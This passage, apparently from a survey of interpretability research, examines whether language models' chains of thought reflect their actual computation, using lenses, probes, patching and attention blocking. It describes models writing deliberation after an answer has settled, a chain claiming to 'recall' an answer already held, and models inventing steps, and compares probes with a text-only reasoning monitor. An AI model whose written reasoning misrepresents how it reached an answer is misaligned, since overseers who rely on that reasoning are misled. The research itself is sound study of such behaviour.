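Liu's experiments concern only the last stage, in which the model turns a finished chain into an answer. They do not show that the earlier steps were useless, because the model may have needed them to work out the number it later copied. For the same reason, altering an early step in a finished chain and leaving the rest in place is a risky way to test a small model. The model will probably copy the old result from the end and give the same answer, even if it could never have produced that result without the step. Deleting everything after the altered step avoids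 this, because the model must then either answer from what remains or write the later steps again.

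## Reading the answer inside the model before it is written

Researchers can edit or cut a model's written steps and infer from its output when it had its answer. Those with access to the model's internal states can instead leave the steps unchanged and look for the answer in the vectors the model computes as it writes.

The question's tokens are the best place to test whether the model has the answer before it starts writing. Tokens cannot draw on later text, so the vectors at these tokens are complete before the model writes a word. If the answer can be read from them, it cannot have come from the written steps. Vectors computed after the chain begins may contain information from the text the model has already written.

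### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

At the end of a forward pass, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with a vector *h* from an earlier layer:

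softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

The result is a ranking of the words the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This works well near the final layer. In earlier layers, the model may represent the same word by a different direction, and the ranking often makes no sense.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference between layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic. It works in three steps:

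1. Take a vector at some layer and position, and calculate how a tiny change to it would change the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts. This gives one matrix *J* for each layer.
3. Multiply the vector by *J* before applying the model's usual output step: softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)).

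The Jacobian for a single prompt would mix a vector's general effect on the model's output with its effect in that particular prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps the general part. Because the calculation includes later positions, the J-lens also picks up words the model may use later. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves every vector unchanged.

When Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", for instance, it immediately gives 49. Gurnee and colleagues found that 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking roughly 70% of the way up the layers, 42 somewhat higher, and 49 only in the final layers. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, appear in the order the calculation needs them, although the model writes neither.

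A model can compute something that never appears in the J-lens, so an answer missing from the lens may still be in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates a little when it describes the J-lens as showing what a model is computing rather than what it is about to predict. When Gurnee and colleagues had a Claude model continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, which requires some record of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers until they asked how long a line was. The J-lens also covers only words that are a single token, and Zahedi and colleagues found that in lower layers it works poorly on words with many senses.

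### Answers readable before any reasoning

Zahedi and colleagues applied both lenses to Gemma-3-4B's vectors for the question about the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, before the model has written "Australia", the J-lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, and the logit lens does so from layer 27. The researchers chose a landmark outside the capital so that the lenses could not simply be picking up the landmark's own city.

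They then asked the model 400 questions, told it to reason step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if the lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began. This criterion is generous because a 40-token prompt has more than a thousand combinations of token and layer. As a control, they applied the same criterion to a plausible wrong answer, such as Lisbon when the correct answer was Madrid.

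| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable with logit lens | Readable with J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: science facts and capitals | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop: a fact about the country where a celebrity was born | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial: deduction and tracking a changing situation | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering: arranging objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

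In the ordering puzzles, wrong answers were readable more often than right ones, probably because each puzzle has several wrong answers and the control used whichever one the lens ranked highest. The right answer was readable in only three or four of the 61 puzzles, so there is no sign that Gemma had solved them in advance, and it seems to have worked them out in writing. Running the same puzzles without a chain would check this, because if Gemma could solve them directly, the lens must have missed the answers.

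The figures for the "retrieval" questions concern recalled facts, not lookup from the prompt. The serial questions are closer to the staff list because their facts are in the prompt, but some of their answers are truth values. A model biased towards "True" could show that word in its states before deducing anything. Because the study kept only correct answers, this bias would look like an early solution, and the wrong-answer control would not reveal it.

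Zahedi and colleagues also made no edits in this experiment, so it shows that the answers were present before the reasoning but not whether the model used them. Gemma may have worked out the same answer again in its chain of thought and taken its final answer from there. In another of their experiments, a fact was readable at two tokens, but the model used it at only one.

A probe can find information that a lens misses, because it learns from examples how the model represents that information. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple probes on the last token before the chain, using five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they averaged the vectors that preceded a final "yes" and subtracted the average of those that preceded a "no". They then scored each new question by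 how closely its vector pointed in the direction of this difference.

To measure success, they used the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, which is 0.5 for a useless probe. These were the ranges across the five models:

| Task | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.81–0.96 |
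| Judging whether a conclusion follows | 0.69–0.88 |

The probes did worst on the logic task, where written steps generally raised accuracy most. This agrees with the lens results for ordering puzzles.

The sports task shows that a good probe score is not enough to conclude that a chain was unnecessary, because the model may answer differently without it. A probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's final answers in advance with a score of 0.96. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with dots in 50 cases where the model had been right, 52% of the answers changed. The dots themselves may have caused some of these changes, since the model got 78% of the sports questions right when told to answer directly.

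### Tracking the answer through a chain

In a long chain, the answer may not be readable at every token. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, a probe that used one token at a time predicted R1's final choice among four options only 32% of the time. They therefore used an attention probe, which combines information from all the tokens so far:

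1. Run the model on many questions and record every token's vector at one layer.
2. Give each token a weight, using a rule that the probe learns, and average the vectors according to these weights.
3. Convert the average into probabilities for A, B, C and D, and adjust the probe to favour the letter the model finally chose.
4. Train it on text cut off at random points, so that it can make a prediction at any stage of the chain.

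Averaged over all stages, the best attention probe predicted R1's final choice 88% of the time. A probe trained on random labels scored 28%, about chance. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that the real probe reads out an answer rather than working one out itself. But random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so a probe trained on them would fail even if it could work out part of the answer.

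#### Three ways to predict the final answer

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. One was forced answering, their name for Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test. The other was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only the text written so far. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text favoured an option. If the probe predicts the answer and the monitor cannot, the model's internal states contain information about the answer that the text does not yet reveal.

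On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were far more accurate than the monitor early in the chain, but the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative when the model keeps writing as if it were still deliberating, even though its internal states already strongly favour its final answer.

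To compute their *performativity rate*, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the chain. They took the slopes of the curves in each twentieth of the chain and averaged the difference:

|slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the chain, while the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%. Measured over the whole chain, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, and the rate is 0.50. These were the actual rates, with forced answering in place of the probe in the last column:

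| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures how quickly the gap between the two methods changes, not how large it is. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be zero. R1's rate of 0.012 therefore means that its text and its states progressed at about the same pace on hard questions. It doesn't mean that the text revealed everything.

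The gap between easy and hard questions is much smaller for gpt-oss than for R1. The rate for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux, while for R1 it is about one thirty-fifth. Poor probe transfer may explain some of this difference, because Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where they averaged 68% accuracy for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern, so poor transfer can't be the only cause.

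Probe accuracy also varies with model size. Boppana and colleagues studied smaller models trained on R1's output. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for R1 itself. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the chain. Small models seem to need more written reasoning for questions that a large model can answer by recall. The exact figures are less certain, because the probes worked at some layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models and failed at others.

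#### Signs of doubt

Chains often contain remarks such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", which might be only a habit of style. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux chains, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. These chains contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

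Backtracking is therefore a sign of real uncertainty, but not a very reliable one. The paper's abstract says that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but a twofold difference doesn't support a claim that strong. Even R1's most confident chains had one about every 50 steps. Whether the moments occurred close to shifts in the probe's prediction also depended on the model, the set of questions and how many steps apart counted as close.

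Two of R1's chains show the contrast. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned the final answer a probability above 90% before the chain began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3. After R1 had considered each option, the probe assigned a 90% probability to an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the chain turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

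#### Stopping the chain

The probe for R1 is well calibrated, so when it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. A developer could therefore use it to end a chain early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's short account of its own study, stopping R1 at 95% confidence and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. For gpt-oss, early stopping saved 61% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 95% of the accuracy, while on GPQA-Diamond it saved 26% and kept 98%.

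### A settled answer or the next word?

A model that compares several options in its chain of thought has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its internal states must contain the information needed to write it, and when a probe detects that information, it can be mistaken for a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before a chain first named a wrong candidate, using only chains in which the right one had not yet appeared. At that token they trained two probes of the same type, one to predict the upcoming name and the other to predict the final answer.

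| Model | Next name predicted | Chance level | Final answer predicted | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The models had probably not solved the puzzles by then, which would explain why the final answer was hard to find. A high score near the end can be misleading, though. For Qwen, a probe for the final answer was right 18% of the time at 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the concluding part of the text, 39% at four tokens before, and 86% at one token before. The 86% alone doesn't show that Qwen had already decided, because the model might only have been about to write the word.

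Exam questions gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues applied an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* to Qwen3-8B's chains for MMLU questions, at places where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat it by 23. Even before the chain had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was ahead by 40 points.

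The probe also seems to track the model's choice, not simply the correct option. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, it predicted the model's letter 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. This supports the view that the model does settle on answers early on exam questions. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues recommend training a second probe for the next mention whenever someone claims to have found an early decision.

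### Comparing text and states at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared what a model had written with its internal states after each step of its chain. They studied nine open models on seven sets of questions, and gave each step two yes-or-no labels:

- *Internal commitment*: the logit lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3.
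- *Written arrival*: the correct answer has appeared somewhere in the chain so far.

The two labels matched on 61.9% of steps, averaged over models and question sets. The labels can disagree in either direction, so the other 38% are not necessarily steps that a model wrote after it had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Pro's exam questions, the answer tended to appear in the text before the lens detected it. A chain that goes through the options may mention the right one without choosing it, and that mention still counts as written arrival.

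The results for MMLU-Pro also vary suspiciously. Agreement was about 90% for four models and between 13% and 25% for the other five. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were in the high group, but the one with 14 billion was in the low group. Such jumps are more likely to come from the measurement than from real differences in how the models reason.

Li and colleagues classify 58% of the mismatches they detected as "confabulated" steps, in which a model continues to write after its answer has settled. However, a step counts as confabulated whenever the two labels disagree and the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02, which can happen even if that probability stays low throughout. About 85% of these steps came from responses in which internal commitment was not at least two steps ahead of the text. The 58% figure therefore shows that little changed during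 many steps, not that the model had decided early.

There is better evidence that many of these steps don't affect the answer. Accuracy stayed the same when Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that fell only into this category, but it dropped when they replaced neighbouring or random steps.

Li and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, which found that the written text and the model's internal states moved together on hard questions. They found less agreement between the two where a chain of thought raised accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. But that correlation depends heavily on one set of planning problems, ProsQA, and a rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. This evidence is too weak to overturn the finding that easy questions produce more performative text.

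### Writing on after the answer has settled

Suppose R1 did have its answer to the "New World Order" question before it wrote anything. Whether its chain is then unfaithful depends partly on what we expect a chain to report.

The chain is arguably unfaithful because R1 writes that it needs to recall the term when its states already point strongly to the final answer. A reader who takes this literally will be wrong about when the model reached its answer and how certain it was. The chain also omits the early recall that may have produced the answer, so it doesn't fully explain the cause. Boppana and colleagues suggest that training encourages this. Because training mainly rewards correct answers, it favours relevant and mostly true text but does little to make a model write briefly or disclose an early answer.

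However, 90% confidence leaves room for error, and further writing can catch mistakes, as it did on the Python question. R1 also lost about 3% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux when its chains were stopped at 95% confidence, so the remaining text must have corrected some answers. A chain that never changes its answer may still have been a real check, since most checks confirm the original answer. Goodfire notes that continuing may be rational if accuracy is all that matters, and does not use "performative" to mean deceptive.

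The later text may also be an explanation. The prompt in *Reasoning Theater* told the models to analyse each question step by step, so the user had asked for a written analysis whether or not the model needed one. A teacher who already knows the answer can still give a correct derivation. But a model may argue just as fluently for a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues point out that relying on a confident first answer is efficient when the answer is right, because the model can ignore a slip in its written steps. When the answer is wrong, the same tendency can lead the model to invent premises or draw conclusions that don't follow.

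It therefore makes more sense to judge each statement separately than to call unfaithful everything the model writes after its answer settles. "I need to recall the term" describes the model's own state, and the probe gives us reason to doubt it. A sentence explaining why option B fits is a claim about history, which can be true no matter how early the model chose B. We would also need evidence that a different result could have changed the answer before calling the later text a check. Scalena and colleagues found some evidence of this for gpt-oss-20b when they altered numbers in the later part of its chains.

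Likewise, if a lens ranked "11" first at the question mark in the question about Ben's meeting, we should doubt a later sentence such as "I don't know yet when the meeting starts", but we would have no reason to doubt "Ben is in room 4".

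## Changing internal states to see what the answer depends on

A lens or a probe can find a value inside a model that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, we can change the value and see whether the answer changes. The standard method is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies the internal state at one layer and token from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the output changes to match the copied state, the answer depended on something in that state.

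### Editing a two-hop question

Zahedi and colleagues edited Gemma-3-4B's internal states on prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, which it does without writing any steps. For patching, they used the same prompt with another city, such as Oakland, whose state capital is Sacramento.

The J-lens shows Texas at two tokens. At "Dallas", Texas is among the lens's top five from layer 6 of 34. At the last token, "is", Texas appears at layer 23 and Austin at layer 26. The lens results alone might suggest that the model carries Texas to the last token and works out the capital there.

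To test this, Zahedi and colleagues swapped Texas for California at each token. A swap changes only the part of the state that the lens reads as the old word:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*ₒ) *d*ₒ + *s* |*h* · *d*ₒ| *d*ₙ

Here *h* is the state, *d*ₒ and *d*ₙ are the lens's unit-length directions for the old and new words, and *s* is the strength of the edit. If the state has a component of 3 along the Texas direction and *s* is 4, the edit removes those 3 units and adds 12 units along the California direction. The rest of the state stays the same.

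The table shows how often each edit produced the new state's or country's capital, at the layer where the edit worked best:

| Edit | U.S. states | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token | 92% | 98% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits never succeeded. At the city token, changing the U.S. state worked better than changing the city, so the later tokens seem to depend on the U.S. state stored there. At the last token, the swap made the model answer "California" without going on to find the capital, Sacramento.

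Copying whole states gives similar results. On the Dallas question, copying the city token's state from the Oakland run changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying the last token's state changed it only from layer 25 onward. At layers 23 and 24, the lens could already decode Texas from the last token's state, even though replacing that entire state did not change the answer.

The evidence that the model doesn't use Texas is weaker from layer 25 on. Copying the last token's whole state changes the answer there, so the only remaining evidence is the failed swap. The swap could also have failed because the lens supplied the wrong direction for the edit.

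*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* supports the same conclusion with a test on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had to name the capital of the country containing a given city. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could identify the country from the state at the last token 92% to 100% of the time, but replacing that whole state changed at most 5% of answers through layer 20. Replacing the state at the city token in layers 4 to 12 changed 82% to 84% of answers.

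So a value can be readable at a token without the model using it there. The same may be true of the answers that Zahedi and colleagues found in Gemma before it wrote any reasoning.

The order in which words appear in a lens can also mislead. On the country questions, swapping the country changed the answer 98% of the time, which suggests that the model did not rely mainly on a memorised direct link from city to capital. Yet at the last token, the J-lens usually showed the capital no later than the country, as if the model had used such a link.

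### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, apply patching to a whole chain of thought. They run a model on a prompt with and without reasoning text. At one layer, they replace the states at the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls (Δ_cot). As a control, they patch the same number of random tokens elsewhere in the prompt and measure the fall again (Δ_ctrl). They count any rise in log-probability as zero.

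The *CoT Mediation Index* (CMI) for that layer is

CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

The index is set to zero if the two falls add up to less than 0.0001, and the denominator has a minimum of 0.001. Bypass is defined as 1 − CMI.

Suppose patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching random tokens lowers it by 0.2. The index is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If patching random tokens also lowered it by 0.6, the index would be 0, even though patching the reasoning had the same effect as before. The index therefore measures only whether the reasoning matters more than other text. It is also a poor measure of the effect's size, since a fall of 0.003 for the reasoning and 0 for random tokens gives the maximum score of 1.

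#### Results on two sets of questions

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues scored a true and a false answer to each of ten questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The prompts contained no chain of thought, only the sentence "Let's think step by step," and the test replaced the model's internal states for that sentence. Of the 20 values, 17 were zero and the largest was 0.0092. The researchers describe this as a near-total bypass of the chain, but it is no evidence about whether a model would use written steps.

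The GSM8K prompts did contain reasoning. The index ranged from 0 to 0.868 across 20 problems and averaged 0.37. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report that problems needing more calculation tended to score higher, but the pattern is loose. They treat a low probability for the right answer as a sign of difficulty, and the problem with the second-lowest probability scored 0.

These values come from DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, and the prompts supplied both the reasoning and the answer. They can show whether a model draws on a worked solution when it assigns a probability to the answer, but not whether a reasoning model depends on steps it wrote itself.

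#### What a zero can miss

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also compared 11 models on StrategyQA. Average scores ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. With only 20 questions per model, small differences between models mean little. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are also identical in every column, including the number of layers, so we should draw no conclusions from either.

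A zero effect at a late layer is especially hard to interpret. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, a model may read the chain in its early layers and move the information to other tokens, after which patching the chain's tokens will have no effect. In the Dallas question, for example, patching the city token at layer 30 would suggest that the answer didn't depend on it, although it did up to layer 24.

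An average over all layers can hide such a model. If it reads the chain in only three of 36 layers, its average index is at most 3/36, or about 0.083, however much the answer depends on what it read there.

### Blocking the route from the prompt or from the chain

Another approach leaves the states alone and blocks attention between parts of the text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the two routes by which a prompt can influence an answer, directly or through the chain. They compare the model's normal probabilities for the answer *A*, given the prompt *P* and the chain *C*, with its probabilities under two restrictions:

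- If the answer cannot attend to the prompt, any change measures the direct route, because the model can no longer use it.
- If the answer cannot attend to the chain, any change measures how much the answer needs the chain.

They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the normal probability of each possible answer and *q* is its probability under the restriction. The divergence is zero if the restriction leaves these probabilities unchanged.

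For the question about Ben's meeting, suppose that only two answers are possible and the model gives these probabilities:

| Attention | 11:00 | 14:00 | Divergence from normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 10% | – |
| Answer cannot attend to the prompt | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Answer cannot attend to the chain | 50% | 50% | 0.37 |

In this case the model appears to take the answer from the chain. If the two divergences were swapped, it would appear to take it directly from the staff list.

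Even when attention to the prompt is blocked, the answer can still depend on more than the chain's words. The chain's tokens could attend to the prompt while the model was writing them, so their internal states may contain facts that the text never mentions. If the answer uses those facts, they appear to come from the chain, even though a person reading it would not find them there.

Jia and colleagues also propose a version that requires no blocking. They calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token's input vector, then compare the prompt's share of the total sensitivity with the chain's share.

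The validation compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Judges found that Qwen acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains and DeepSeek in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen's chains as more faithful. The sensitivity measures did, but the measure of how necessary the chain is to the answer rated DeepSeek's chains as more faithful.

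This may have happened because the hint was in the prompt. A model that follows a hint and says so in its chain of thought can still copy the hinted answer from the prompt when it cannot attend to the chain. The chain would then look unnecessary even though it was an honest report. With only two models, the sensitivity measures could also have ranked them correctly by chance.

The measure of the direct route has a different problem. After one model was trained on code repair, the measure's value depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer, but the direction of this effect was inconsistent. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the sensitivity measures and recommend the others as additional checks.

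### Copied from the prompt or computed?

Patching can show that an internal state affects the answer, but not what the state contains. If replacing the state changes the answer, the model may have used an intermediate result that it computed without writing it out, or only a number that it looked up in the prompt.

This distinction matters for a claim by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They studied small arithmetic problems such as this one:

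> *a* = 1 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 2. What is *a*?

The model needs the sub-answer *b* = 5 to reach *a* = 6. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), refers to whether a model settles the answer before it starts writing or through writing.

Kudo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sub-answer and the final answer from the model's internal states at every token and layer. They counted a value as worked out once probe accuracy reached 90%. Before the chain began, the probes were right 50.5% of the time for the sub-answer and 17.9% of the time for the final answer. Inside the chain, they were right 95% to 100% of the time. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute sub-answers only as they write, so the chain faithfully reflects the computation. In their patching experiments, changing the internal states at the input tokens barely affected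 the chain.

The argument holds only if a probe can find any value the model has. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* tests this assumption on the easiest case, a digit that appears in the prompt.

#### Ten prompts that differ in one digit

The test uses minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. A word problem about stickers might come in ten copies, with the number of stickers running from 30 to 39. Any difference between the copies' internal states must come from that last digit. Subtracting the average state of the ten copies from each copy's state removes the story and the other numbers, and a probe can then be used to detect the digit in what remains.

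The test covered two ordinary models and two looped ones, which run the same layers several times. These were the probes' success rates at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would give 10%:

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (looped) | 92–97% | 15–23% |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | 79% on average | 14–17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88% on average | 12–14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% on average | 13–27% |

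The digit was present in all four models, but a standard probe, which is given one prompt at a time, could barely read it, because changing the digit alters the state far less than changing the story does. More training examples helped, but even with more than 45,000 questions the best standard probe reached only 52%. The minimal-pair probe can show that a digit is present, but it needs all ten versions of a question, so it cannot read the digit from a single new prompt.

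The 90% threshold has the same weakness. On Kudo and colleagues' task, a standard probe read the first number in *b*'s equation only 59% of the time at the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B, although it could be read 100% of the time using minimal pairs. The threshold would therefore count that number as missing from the model's state.

A successful probe is also ambiguous. Even irrelevant details, such as the colour of some benches in an inserted sentence, could be read from the model's internal state at the last token. If the 3 and the 2 can both be read there, a probe can learn to predict their sum, whether or not the model has added them.

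#### Changing the operation

To rule this out, the protocol first estimates how well a probe could predict the sum from separate copies of the two numbers. A result above that level means the model has combined them. But the model may have mixed them in a general way that makes both their sum and their difference readable, so the protocol next changes the operation. A computed value should be 5 for 3 + 2 and 1 for 3 − 2. If the model has only mixed the numbers, changing the sign should make little difference to which value is easier to read.

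The protocol applies this test to the part of the state that varies between prompts, after removing what copies of the numbers (and, where necessary, the answer) can explain. It then compares how much of the remaining variation the sum and the difference each account for. These were the results for Ouro-1.4B on problems of the form *a* + *b* − *c* or *a* − *b* − *c*, just before the last digit of the answer:

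| Problem | Explained by *a* + *b* | Explained by *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First step adds | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| First step subtracts | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The needed value leads by 0.2 points in the first row and 0.7 in the second, an average of 0.45. Dividing this by the average share that the needed value explains, 0.7%, gives about 0.64. That is above the threshold of 0.30, which none of 420 artificial data sets containing only mixtures had passed. Ouro's state therefore follows the operation, though the signal is very small.

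Even so, Ouro may not have worked out *a* + *b* as a separate step. Adding *c* back to the final answer gives the same value, and no probe can distinguish the two. The test can also detect a value that a model never uses. In small transformers trained for the study, it was positive wherever the value was present, including at tokens where changing the value had no effect.

#### Changing the value without its copies

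Testing whether the model uses the value requires another edit, which the paper calls a clamp. The clamp replaces only the part of the state that encodes the candidate value with the corresponding part from another prompt. A computed value can share directions with the numbers it came from, so the clamp first excludes the directions that encode the copied digit.

On Kudo and colleagues' task, a clamp that included the copied digit's directions changed the sub-answer that Qwen2.5-7B wrote in 30% of pairs. A clamp that excluded those directions changed it in only 2%, so most of the sub-answer's apparent effect had come from the copied digit.

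To check that the clamp could detect an effect, the study also tried it where the answer was known. In the question about a city's country and capital, clamping changed the answer in 79% of pairs at the city token and in none at the last token. The result for Ouro was unclear. Clamping *a* + *b* changed the answer's last digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random clamp.

#### The verdict on sub-answers

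Weaker tests would have contradicted Kudo and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-7B, a standard probe recovered the sub-answer 64% of the time before the chain, and the model had clearly combined the two numbers in *b*'s equation. But the operation test was inconclusive at every position, with or without a chain.

With a chain, the model seems to work from the numbers themselves. In Kudo and colleagues' format, the chain repeats *b*'s equation before solving it. When the study replaced the model's state at either of two positions before the chain, from layer 12 on, the written sub-answer did not change in any of 40 pairs. In a shorter format without the repeated equation, replacing the state at the end of *b*'s equation changed the written sub-answer in 96% of pairs, and so did replacing only the copied digit. These tests can't show whether the model also has an unused sub-answer before the chain begins.

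The evidence is stronger for direct answers. It comes from pairs of problems like these, which have the same answer but different sub-answers:

| | Equations | Sub-answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *a* = 1 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Partner | *a* = 2 + *b*, *b* = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |

If the model's sub-answer changes to the partner's before it answers the original problem, it should calculate 1 + 4 and say 5. Because 5 is not the answer to either problem, the effect of a carried sub-answer is easy to recognise.

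The prompt has five tokens between the end of *b*'s equation and the token just before the answer. Replacing the whole state at all five, in every layer, produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the number that differed did so in 88% to 90%. So the model does not seem to store the sub-answer by itself at any of those five tokens. It probably computes the answer late from the original numbers, or recalls a memorised result for that combination.

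This fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about sub-answers, but their probe could not have established it, because a probe can recover information that the answer does not depend on. Without a chain of thought, a probe recovered the sub-answer up to 58% of the time at the last prompt token, yet replacing the whole state there had no effect on the answer.

The model may still do some early work on the final answer. When the two problems had different answers, replacing the same five states produced the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, which could count as part of the prompt or as the start of the output. The retest also covers only one of the nine models in the original study, and only single-digit problems.

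### When the test changes the model's behaviour

All of these interventions rest on the assumption that a model works in the same way after an edit as before it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found evidence that it may not. They gave gpt-oss-20b three-digit additions to solve in steps:

> 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647

They then changed one number in a step and checked what the model wrote next. If "604 + 40" becomes "704 + 40", a model that relies on the written number should continue with 744. Across five kinds of step and 256 chains, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it just had to copy the finished sum into its conclusion, it used the edited number only about half the time.

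Taken alone, this suggests the answer often doesn't depend on the steps. But Kang and colleagues let the model continue and examined 60 of the continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the other 23.3%, it reached the right answer by inventing an extra step or ignoring the steps it had written.

If the model detects an error, it may not rely on a step it would otherwise have used. To test this on the second addition in the chain, Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from 20 other problems, in runs with and without edits, and made the model use those patterns while it processed an edited chain.

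| Attention pattern | Model follows the edited number |
|---|---|
| Its own, free to react to the edit | 21.1% |
| Recorded from other edited chains | 14.7% |
| Recorded from unedited chains | 73.3% |

The model often followed the edit when it was forced to attend as it would to a correct chain. It rarely did so when the imposed attention pattern came from an edited chain, so imposing a recorded pattern was not enough by itself. The edit seems to have caused the model to shift its attention away from the changed number.

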